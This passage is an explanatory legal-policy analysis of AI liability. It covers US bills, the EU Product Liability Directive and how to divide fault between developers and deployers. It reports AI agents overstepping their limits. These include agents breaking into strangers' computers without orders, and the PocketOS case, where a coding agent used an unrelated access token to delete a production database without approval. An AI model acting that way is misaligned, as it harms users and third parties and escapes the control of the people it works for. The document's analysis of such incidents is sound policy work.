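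Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy chose a standard closer to negligence. Their bill would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. According to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, developers and operators of agents would face criminal as well as civil liability. Requiring fault makes more sense for criminal liability, because punishing a company that took every reasonable precaution would be hard to justify.

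The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress in December 2026, combines new oversight powers with a liability rule. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The rule would probably cover the agent that broke into a stranger's computers without being told to, but not an agent that did so on its user's orders. Any such clause should state whether reasonable care is a defence, because "liable" alone could mean negligence or strict liability.

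| Proposal | Status | What the victim must show | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model bill | A defect caused the harm | Anyone whom state product law protects |
| ARCH Act | Model bill | A frontier model caused catastrophic harm | Anyone who suffered that harm |
| A5607 | In committee, November 2026 | Use of the chatbot caused an injury | Users |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | A developer's agent caused the harm | Third parties |
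| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A model's unintended action caused the harm | Third parties |

### The case for strict liability

Supporters of strict liability doubt that courts can judge well whether an AI developer took enough care. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) argues that proving negligence or a defect is an impossible burden when the evidence is "locked inside a few frontier AI developers' labs". In the example, the victims would face this burden if their lawyers never learned of the monitoring system. Even with full access to the records, a judge would have to choose between experts who disagree about how much a test reduces the risk of a harm that has never happened.

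Developers control the risk more than anyone else, because they choose the training data and the safeguards and decide when a model is ready. A developer that has to pay for harm even when it has taken care has a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of yet. That incentive matters more for AI than for an old industry, where most useful precautions are already standard.

Strict liability may also give developers less reason to avoid looking for risks. A developer pays for harm whether or not it knew of the danger, and finding the danger early gives it a chance to prevent the harm. Developers would still have some reason not to test, because the results could help victims prove causation.

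Agents provide a further argument, because the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is difficult when no human intended the intrusion. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for legal changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Weil's statement to Bloomberg is a little too broad, since a victim who could prove that the developer was careless might still win in negligence, but it is right about a careful developer whose agent still does damage.

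Defenders of existing law think courts can adapt. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, accepts that some rules may need adjustment but finds no evidence that AI requires a completely different system, because the existing rules "were all created with flexibility in mind". Judges who are not doctors or pilots have assessed care in medicine and aviation, but they could rely on professional standards that had developed over decades, and AI developers have few such standards.

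If a safety code requires developers to test for known dangers and keep the results, victims will find it easier to show which precautions a developer left out. In the example, if the chance that a court notices the missing monitoring system rose from 30% to 70%, the developer would buy the system under negligence. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest for dangers that a code does not yet deal with well.

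### Objections to strict liability

#### Less innovation

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues that fragmented state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Frazier also thinks it is too early to apply existing tort law (the law of civil wrongs) to AI because the industry's norms are still forming. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) was written in reply. Frazier's point about norms is an argument against negligence, which depends on them, but not against strict liability, which a court can apply without knowing what a normal developer does.

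Strict liability can discourage innovation, and the example shows when this is harmful. Suppose the model earns $3 million a year before the cost of the monitoring system and any damages. Under negligence with accurate courts, the developer pays $2 million for the system and releases the model at a profit of $1 million. Under strict liability, its costs, including damages, are $4 million, so it does not release the model. If nobody else benefits, this is the right result, because the model's cost to society exceeds its value. But if users and the public gain more than $1 million beyond what they pay, society is worse off without the model.

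AI probably has many benefits of this sort. A medical discovery made with a model can help people who never paid the developer. One response is to reward such benefits directly, through government grants or prizes, without leaving accident victims to bear their own losses. Another is to limit strict liability to a few serious harms, as the ARCH Act does. The Act's computing threshold also exempts most of the small developers Frazier worries about.

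Strict liability could also slow the spread of AI systems that are safer than what they replace. A self-driving car that crashes half as often as a human driver may become too expensive if its maker pays for every crash while human drivers pay only when they are careless. *Insuring emerging risks* recommends strict liability for only some AI harms, and possibly lighter rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars.

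#### Pressure on open-weight release

A developer that has released a model's weights cannot monitor, repair or recall other people's copies, and may earn nothing from most of the people who use them. The ARCH Act would still make the developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Some companies would probably stop releasing the weights of their best models, which would hurt researchers and small businesses that cannot afford to train their own.

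Supporters can reply that this loss of control also makes release more dangerous, and that a developer who chooses to release the weights should take the possible harm into account. That is fair for a model that gives real help with a bioweapon, but the bill's foreseeability limit may do little to protect developers of less dangerous models. People have warned about the misuse of open models for years, so a court could treat almost any attack as foreseeable. A drafter could instead exempt a developer whose tests, including tests with the safeguards removed, showed that the model added little to what an attacker could already do. The quality of the tests would then matter again, but only for developers who claimed the exemption.

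A forum proposal, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would put strict liability on whoever deploys an open model. It compares a deployer to a farmer whose animals damage a neighbour's land. The rule would leave developers free to release weights and would work well when the deployer is an ordinary business. It would do little about terrorists, who cannot pay for a catastrophe and are unlikely to fear a lawsuit.

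#### Liability for other people's misuse

Critics also think it unfair to make a developer pay for a crime someone else chose to commit. A car maker does not pay when a robber uses its car to escape. Under negligence, a developer would be liable for misuse only if it had failed to take reasonable care to prevent it, but under the ARCH Act even excellent safeguards would be no defence. The law has not settled how developers and users should share responsibility, as a researcher at the Center for a New American Security told Eastland.

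The comparison with a car is weaker when the model supplied a skill that the criminal lacked. The developer's decisions about training and safeguards matter a great deal if its model taught an amateur to make a pathogen, but hardly matter if an attacker used the model only to correct the spelling in a threatening letter. A strict liability clause should therefore cover misuse only when the model substantially increased the attacker's ability to do the harm. For this limit, the ARCH Act relies on the word "caused" and general doctrines of causation.

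The objection has little force when an agent acts against a stranger without anyone's orders. No criminal intervened between the developer and the harm, and the stranger had no chance to negotiate a contract or choose a safer product. The Institute for Law & AI has published a defence of liability on the ground that many AI harms will be traceable to particular systems and the people behind them. That is more likely for a logged intrusion than for an idea a student picked up from a chatbot.

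These differences favour strict liability for catastrophes and for harm to strangers from agents' unprompted actions, with negligence or product liability for most other harms. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, also mixes standards by allowing claims for both negligent design and unreasonably dangerous defects (Bexis, 2025). A clause on agents might read: "A developer is liable for injury or loss that its model causes to a third party through an act that neither the developer nor the user intended, whether or not the developer took reasonable care and whether or not the model was defective." The last two phrases rule out the defences that a company would otherwise try first. "Third party" excludes the firm using the agent, which can still sue under its contract or for a defect.

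## Making defect and cause provable

The developer usually holds the evidence of a defect and of what caused the harm, so a victim with a good claim can still lose.

In a hypothetical case, Marta, who lives in Munich, buys a newly launched AI home assistant in January 2027. It controls her heating through another company's thermostat and takes forecasts from a weather service. Before a week away in February, she asks it to keep her bills low. The heating goes off during a hard frost, a pipe bursts and water ruins her floors. When she comes home, she slips and breaks her wrist.

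### Why Marta might lose

The thermostat's history shows that it received a command to switch off, but only the developer's logs would show why. Without those logs, the developer can blame a faulty thermostat, a wrong forecast or Marta's own request for low bills.

Marta's lawyer could set up the same assistant and repeat the request. But AI models choose their outputs partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. If the assistant switches off the heating in a share *r* of such cases, the chance that *n* tests all miss the fault is

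(1 − r)^n.

If a fault appears once in 100 requests, 50 tests would miss it about 60% of the time. The lawyer would need about 300 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Yet if 100,000 households made the same request, about 1,000 would lose their heating. The developer may also have updated the model by the time the lawyer starts testing, and tests on the June version prove little about the February one.

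Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that opaque systems and long chains of companies regularly leave claimants short of evidence. As one remedy, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts use a causal graph to trace fault among developers, deployers and users. In Marta's case, the graph would connect her request, the forecast, the assistant's command and the thermostat. It would help a judge organise the evidence, but somebody would first have to obtain the logs.

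### Product, defect and updates in the EU's revised directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with this problem more fully than most laws. It expressly makes software a product, whether the maker charges for it or supplies it free in the course of business. Its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer (DataGuidance, *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*, 2024). Marta could therefore claim even if the assistant had been free, whereas most free users could not under India's consumer law.

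Under the Directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. Marta can claim for her wrist, her floors and the family photographs on a flooded computer, but not for her clients' files or a camera she uses only for work.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, and several of the listed factors suit AI:

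- how people can reasonably be expected to use the product
- the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale
- the foreseeable effect of other products used with it, such as Marta's thermostat
- safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity.

People are entitled to expect that a heating assistant will not let their pipes freeze to save money. The developer's later update gives Marta only limited help, because releasing a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

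The Directive normally lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and the cause is within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a developer that runs its model on its own servers will almost always have it. If an update on 1 February made Marta's assistant too eager to save energy, the developer cannot escape liability by showing that the January version was safe.

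A developer has another defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Frost is well known to burst pipes, so the defence would not help against Marta, but it could matter a great deal when an agent behaves in a way nobody has seen before. Countries may exclude the defence in some circumstances.

### Court-ordered disclosure and the presumptions

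Once Marta has sued, she can ask the court to order disclosure. She must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, which she can probably do with the thermostat's history, a plumber's report and a copy of her request. The court then orders the developer to hand over relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, since raw logs would be of little use to her.

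Marta still bears the burden of proof, but the Directive lightens it with rebuttable presumptions, which are facts a court accepts until the other side disproves them.

| The court presumes | If Marta shows that | Her prospects |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Good if it withholds the log |
| A defect | The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such damage | Poor unless a law sets one for home assistants |
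| A defect | An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | Uncertain, because the developer may say the assistant did as she asked |
| That the defect caused the damage | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Good, since a pipe often bursts when heating fails in a frost |
| A defect, its causal role or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and what she alleges is likely | Fair, with a good expert |

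A binding duty in a safety code, such as one to test agents for dangerous commands, could count as a mandatory requirement under the second row. The EU AI Act will supply some such requirements, but the EU has postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

The last row is the fallback for cases where even full logs do not explain what happened. How much the word "likely" helps victims depends on the country's usual standard of proof. A German judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, so accepting a likely one makes the victim's case easier to prove. Indian consumer commissions already decide on the balance of probabilities, which may be nearly the same standard as "likely". If so, an Indian statute would need a lower threshold, such as "a real possibility", to give victims much help.

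Marta's result depends on what the developer does with its log.

| What the developer does | Without disclosure duties or presumptions | Under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over a log showing the command | She may win, but has to prove both the defect and its role in the burst | She can prove the defect, and the court presumes that it caused the burst |
| Refuses to hand it over | She probably loses | The court presumes a defect, and probably causation as well |
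| Deleted it before she complained | She probably loses | She may have to rely on the fallback |

The developer can rebut all these presumptions. If the plumber had found that the pipe cracked in the autumn, the developer could show that the heating made no difference, and Marta would lose. That is the right result, and strict liability would produce it too.

The third case exposes a weakness, because the court can order disclosure only of evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A developer with no log may not count as failing to disclose. Unless another law requires it to keep records, a developer could improve its position in court by deleting them early.

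### Which countries have adopted the Directive

Member states had to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only three that had finished by about August: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had prepared drafts and seven had taken first steps. The law firm found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

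Germany followed in October, when the Bundestag passed its law, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also adopt the Directive, although it is outside the EU.

In a country that has missed the deadline, a victim generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they will struggle to read a presumption into a statute that doesn't contain one.

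National versions may also differ, even though the Directive mostly forbids stricter or looser rules. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", and courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this. Finland will continue to disallow the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany retains it except for genetic engineering.

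The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which left products launched on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. A start date based on launch is harder to apply to software than to products that stay the same after sale. If a developer launched a chatbot in 2025 and has updated it every month since, lawyers can argue over when it became a new product. A drafter can avoid this argument by applying new rules to all harm that occurs after a set date.

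### What the Directive leaves out

If a stranger's AI agent deletes a business's customer records, the business has no claim under the Directive. The Directive also excludes purely financial losses, even for consumers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses from its AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable under the Directive for injuries the agent causes, but not for money it loses. Someone wrongly refused a job by a biased system also has no claim, unless the refusal led to damage the Directive covers.

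Liability for harmful advice is less certain. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though a column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The Directive's preamble also excludes information from the meaning of "product". If Marta's assistant had only advised her to turn off the heating, its developer would compare the advice to the newspaper column. She could reply that her complaint is about unsafe software, which is a product, and that the newspaper had no software to fix. Her argument is better, but a drafter should remove the doubt by stating in the statute that a model's output is part of the product.

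The Directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It probably does not cover harm from a model still in testing, because the developer has not placed the model on the market or put it into service.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Both companies and individuals could have brought claims under it, and it did not limit the types of loss. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* sets out the directive's two main tools.

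The first was disclosure. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, even before a lawsuit if the company had refused a potential claimant's request for it. The court could also have ordered the company to preserve evidence. If the company disobeyed either order during a lawsuit, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care.

The second was a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The victim first had to show three things:

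1. The defendant broke a legal duty meant to prevent this type of harm, or the court presumed that it did.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
3. The output caused the harm.

If the business with the deleted records had shown that the agent's developer skipped a test the law required, the court could have presumed that the missing test led to the agent's break-in. But a billing agent is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the business could not have used the new disclosure power, and the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. Kullas and Harta (2024) explain in *AI Liability* that the proposal also did not cover AI that merely informed a person's decision. The proposal would therefore have helped only some of the victims whom product liability leaves out.

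#### Why the Commission dropped it

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement came just after the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. *Anatomy of a Fall*, published by Verfassungsblog (2025), says that American pressure may have contributed but that the proposal was in trouble before the summit. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the proposal would have led to different rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025).

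Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that the proposal's supporters in the European Parliament blamed its withdrawal on the technology industry's pressure for simpler rules. The official notice appeared on 6 October 2025, and in December the Parliament's legal affairs committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court.

Virkkunen's objection had some merit, because the proposal left the definition of fault to national law and allowed countries to adopt rules more favourable to victims. But withdrawing the proposal left the differences between national laws in place. A July 2025 study for the Parliament found both directives inadequate and recommended strict liability for high-risk systems instead, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

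#### The calls to revive it

The agent break-ins of 2026 reopened the question. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

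According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), Jozef Síkela said on the Commission's behalf that it had supported the proposal but that national governments had been very reluctant. He pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive as existing protection. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had already answered that argument in an interview, saying that fines punish companies without compensating anyone.

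Benifei is right about the AI Act, but the Product Liability Directive does compensate people. Van Sparrentak argued that AI companies should be liable like the maker of an exploding phone charger, and for injured consumers the Directive already does roughly that. The case for a new law is stronger for businesses, financial losses and models still in testing. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute notes that existing law does not fully protect European businesses from AI companies' experiments. Reviving the 2022 text unchanged would not be enough, because its disclosure power covered only high-risk systems.

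### Drafting the rules on evidence

#### Logs

To reconstruct what happened to Marta's heating, an expert would need logs of her request, the forecast the assistant received, its commands to the thermostat and any safety warnings it overrode. The developer should also record the model's version and settings, and keep a working copy of each version so that an expert can test in June the version that was running in February.

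The time limits for suing are a useful guide to how long developers should keep these records. Under the Directive, a victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, which is much too short, since Marta could easily spend that long in a dispute with her insurer.

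But keeping every private conversation for ten years would create a serious privacy risk. A reasonable compromise would be to keep model versions, test results and records of changes for ten years, and an agent's commands to devices and other companies' systems for three. Developers could delete ordinary conversations after one year unless they had received a complaint or learned of an incident. In that case, they should keep those records until the dispute ends or the time for suing runs out.

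A duty to keep records needs a consequence in court. Otherwise, some developers will pay a small fine rather than keep a damaging log. A clause might read: "If a developer has not kept a record that this Act requires, the court shall presume that the record would have supported the claimant, unless the developer proves otherwise." This would close the gap in the third case of Marta's claim.

#### Timing of disclosure

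The Directive requires disclosure only after a victim has sued, although countries may keep their own rules on earlier disclosure. Marta would benefit from seeing the log before suing, because it might show that she should sue the thermostat's maker instead. Companies fear that early disclosure would invite requests from people with no real claim.

The drafter can meet both concerns by setting different access rules for different evidence. Anyone who reports a plausible injury could obtain the log of their own incident within, say, 30 days, without a court order. Obtaining test results, internal reports or records of other users' incidents would require a lawsuit and a court order. The right to the log should not depend on whether the system is high-risk, because people injured by low-risk systems need the evidence just as much.

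Disclosure can make developers more reluctant to look for risks. Reed Smith warns companies that in many EU countries they may have to hand over their in-house lawyers' advice. If the code requires specific tests and the court presumes that any missing results would have been unfavorable to the developer, the developer gains little by skipping the tests.

#### Trade secrets

The Directive requires courts to consider trade secrets when deciding whether disclosure is proportionate, and lets them protect secrets that a company must disclose. A judge could close part of the hearing to the public or allow only the lawyers and an expert to read a document. A drafter should make these protections the normal response to a claim of secrecy, so that a company cannot use the claim to withhold evidence altogether.

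Few cases would require a developer to hand over the model's weights. An expert could test the relevant version under supervision on the developer's own computers. This would avoid creating another copy that could be stolen. The developer should not choose the tests or see the results before the court does.

#### Technical experts

If Marta's loss is €30,000, hiring an expert to run hundreds of tests could cost much of what she hopes to recover. The developer already employs people who understand the system. Leaving each side to find its own expert therefore favours the developer, especially in a consumer court designed for people without lawyers.

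The court could instead appoint an independent expert from a public list. A levy on developers would cover the cost at first, and the company would repay it if it lost. A public AI safety institute could maintain the list and test systems itself. India's Consumer Protection Act already lets commissions send goods to a laboratory for analysis, and an amendment could extend this to AI systems. Experts should have to declare recent work for developers, since many qualified experts will have worked for one.

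However, free experts could weaken the presumptions. Under the withdrawn directive, the presumption of causation would not have applied to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise. A developer could similarly argue under the Product Liability Directive that proof is no longer "excessively difficult". The statute should provide that access to a public expert does not by itself defeat a presumption. Marta will still need the presumption if the expert tests the February model 300 times and cannot explain why it switched off her heating.

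## Dividing liability between developers and deployers

A victim who has proved a defect and its effects may find that several companies contributed to the harm. A statute can divide liability among them by role or by control, or hold them jointly and severally liable. India's Consumer Protection Act divides it by role, with different rules for manufacturers, sellers and service providers. Under a control rule, a court asks how far each company could have prevented the harm. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can recover the whole loss from any one of them, and that company then has to collect the others' shares.

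The hacking bill that Graham describes would make both developers and deployers liable, but a law also needs a rule for how much each one pays.

### The deletion at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database that held customers' bookings at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. No human approved the deletion, according to *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026).

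PocketOS's founder described what happened the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was working in a test environment when its login details failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete live data. One command removed the database and the backups stored with it. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

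*AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* (Computing) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), so the lasting loss was probably much smaller than Crane feared.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later article. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people online blamed Crane instead. All four companies controlled something that might have prevented the loss.

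| Company | What it controlled | Possible precaution | Likely role under the AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model's training | Train the model to ask before deleting data | Developer |
| Cursor | The coding tool | Block destructive commands without approval | Developer of the tool, deployer of the model |
| Railway | Access tokens and deletion | Delay every deletion | Unclear |
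| PocketOS | Its own files and backups | Keep a recent backup elsewhere | Deployer |

A statute that covers only developers and deployers has no obvious place for Railway, although its system carried out the deletion immediately. Someone who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, according to the company's own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Railway has since added the same delay for commands sent by programs.

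In American federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a fix made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. But Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a court admit the fix to prove control, if the company denies having control. If liability depended on control, companies would therefore have a little more reason to hesitate before fixing a fault.

Most of the control over an agent has to be in place before it acts. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) warns that monitoring might not work for agents that operate at unprecedented speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a court would learn more from the agent's permissions and the location of the backups than from who was supposed to be monitoring it.

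### How the AI LEAD Act divides liability

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The last action BillTrack50 lists is its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a victim can sue a developer on four grounds:

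- careless design
- inadequate instructions or warnings
- breach of an express warranty, meaning a specific promise about the product
- a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer took all possible care.

The warranty ground could help in a case like PocketOS's. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that "can stop" commands that would destroy live systems. Cursor might reply that by saying "can" it did not promise that the guardrails would always work.

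A deployer is liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function or design that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Using the system as the developer intended does not count as substantial modification or intentional misuse.

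Neither ground makes a deployer liable for carelessness alone. PocketOS used a coding tool for coding, so its lack of a recent separate backup would not make it liable to the rental companies under the Act. A clinic would not be liable under the Act either if its nurses approved a chatbot's replies without reading them. State negligence law might still apply, because the Act overrides state law only where the two conflict. But a safety code that gives deployers duties needs another ground of liability, for deployers that break them.

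#### Leaving the case and standing in

A deployer that is not liable on either ground can ask the court to dismiss it from the case. The court must do so if the developer is a party, is subject to the court's jurisdiction and can pay any likely judgment. This spares a small clinic, for example, the cost of defending a lawsuit over a model it did not build.

However, a developer that looks solvent when the court dismisses the clinic from the case may become insolvent before a long trial ends. The Act pauses the deadline for suing until final judgment, which might let the victim sue the clinic again, but the Act leaves open whether the dismissal is final. A drafter should let the victim bring the deployer back into the case if the developer does not pay.

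If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. The deployer can then seek repayment, called *indemnity*, from the developer, including legal fees. If the deployer was also at fault, it can recover only the developer's share. Indemnity is worth little against a bankrupt company, but it may be useful against a foreign one. The Act also requires foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers.

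The stand-in rule gives businesses a reason to avoid developers that could never pay for the harm they cause. A hospital group can check a developer's finances, but a village clinic probably can't. The rule requires deployers to stand in for insolvent developers, but not the reverse.

#### Two gaps in the Act

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can sue. A toy car usually has one obvious maker, but at PocketOS both Anthropic and Cursor could count as developers. The Act has no rule for dividing damages between two developers, so a court would have to find one in other law.

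The Act may also exclude companies as claimants. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, and its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". But section 301 gives the right to sue only to individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. PocketOS and the rental companies might therefore be unable to sue under a law that seems meant to protect them. A drafter can avoid this by giving the right to any "person" and defining that word to include companies, as the Act does elsewhere.

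### Vermont's H.792

H.792, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026), shares much of the federal bill's wording but is easier on both developers and deployers. As introduced, the bill was to take effect on 1 July 2026. It covers generative AI and a list of "high-impact" systems, including companion chatbots. Developers are liable only if they fail to take reasonable care, with no equivalent of the federal bill's strict liability ground.

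In Vermont, as under the federal bill, a deployer is liable as the developer if it substantially changes a system or intentionally misuses it. But Vermont also requires that the misuse go against the developer's express warranty. Few deployers would meet that test, because a warranty is normally a promise by the developer, not a rule for the customer.

H.792 also excludes small businesses from its definition of a deployer, and it defines a small business as one with fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users of its product. Because of the "or", a bank with 5,000 employees could be excluded if its AI lending tool had 9,000 users. Changing the word to "and" would limit the exclusion to businesses that meet both conditions.

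Another drafting error hurts victims. To prove that a design was defective, they must show that the developer "accounted for" foreseeable unintended uses of its systems. Read literally, this requires them to prove that the developer did something right. The sponsors presumably meant "failed to account for".

The bills differ most in what happens when the developer cannot pay. Under Vermont's bill, a deployer can reduce its damages by the percentage of responsibility it proves belongs to the developer. The deployer never has to pay the developer's share, so the victim bears whatever part of it the developer cannot pay.

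### Dividing a $10 million loss

Suppose an AI system causes a loss of $10 million. A court finds the developer 60% at fault, the deployer 30% and the victim 10%, but the deployer is insolvent and can pay nothing. If each company is liable only for its own share, the victim recovers $6 million from the developer. Under joint and several liability, the developer must also cover the deployer's $3 million, so the victim recovers $9 million and bears only the $1 million attributed to their own fault.

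The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law that American law commissioners wrote in 1977, offers a compromise. It divides the missing $3 million between the developer and the victim six to one, in proportion to their fault, so the developer pays about $8.6 million in total.

The table also shows the opposite case, in which the developer is insolvent and the deployer can pay. For the two bills, it assumes that both companies broke the relevant provisions. The federal bill has no rule on a victim's own fault, so the table assumes that a court would deduct the victim's 10% share.

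| Rule | Victim recovers if the deployer is insolvent | Victim recovers if the developer is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $6 million | $3 million |
| Joint and several | $9 million | $9 million |
| Missing share divided by fault | $8.6 million | $7.5 million |
| AI LEAD Act | $6 million or $9 million | $9 million |
| H.792 | Probably $9 million | $3 million |

The uncertainty in the AI LEAD Act comes from one sentence. If both companies contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable", but only for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The first phrase normally means the developer owes $9 million, while the second suggests $6 million. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, omits the second phrase, which suggests the sponsors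 may have intended the larger sum.

H.792 has a similar sentence, but its separate reduction for deployers makes the meaning clearer. Deployers would not need the reduction if every company paid only its own share. A Vermont court would therefore have good reason to make a solvent developer pay the full $9 million.

### Control-based shares and joint liability

Dividing liability by control puts the cost of harm on the companies that could have prevented it. If Railway could have saved PocketOS's data with a 48-hour delay, making Railway pay gives it a reason to add the delay, which it would not have if PocketOS paid for everything. This is also the argument for the Indian proposal to match each party's liability to its control over the system.

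But companies will disagree about who had control. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that Railway's process did not make it obvious which to choose. A court would have to decide whether the fault lay in PocketOS's choice of token or in how Railway had designed that choice. Before that, the rental companies would have to learn how Railway's tokens worked just to find out whom to sue.

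Joint liability spares victims this work. They can sue one company that is clearly liable and leave it to pursue the others. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes this approach when several companies are liable for the same damage.

Critics object that joint liability makes the richest company pay for other people's faults. If *d* is the developer's share of the fault and *p* is the insolvent deployer's, the developer pays

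(d + p) / d

times its own share. In the $10 million case, that is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 times. But if the developer were only 5% at fault and the deployer 85%, the developer would pay 18 times its share, or $9 million instead of $500,000. A victim's lawyer would then have every reason to look for some small fault at a large AI company.

Developers might respond by refusing to supply startups, or by demanding proof that their customers can pay damages. Some of this screening would be useful, since a developer should hesitate to sell a medical model to a company with no assets. But it would also favour large, established deployers over small, careful ones. Developers that release their models' weights could not screen users at all.

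The statute can avoid much of the conflict by making the companies jointly liable to the victim and dividing the loss among them according to how much control each had. If every company can pay, each ends up paying the same amount as it would if it were liable only for its own share. The outcomes differ only when a company is insolvent or out of reach and someone else has to cover its share. That should usually be a solvent company that shared the fault rather than the victim, because the company had at least some say over whom it supplied or which model it bought.

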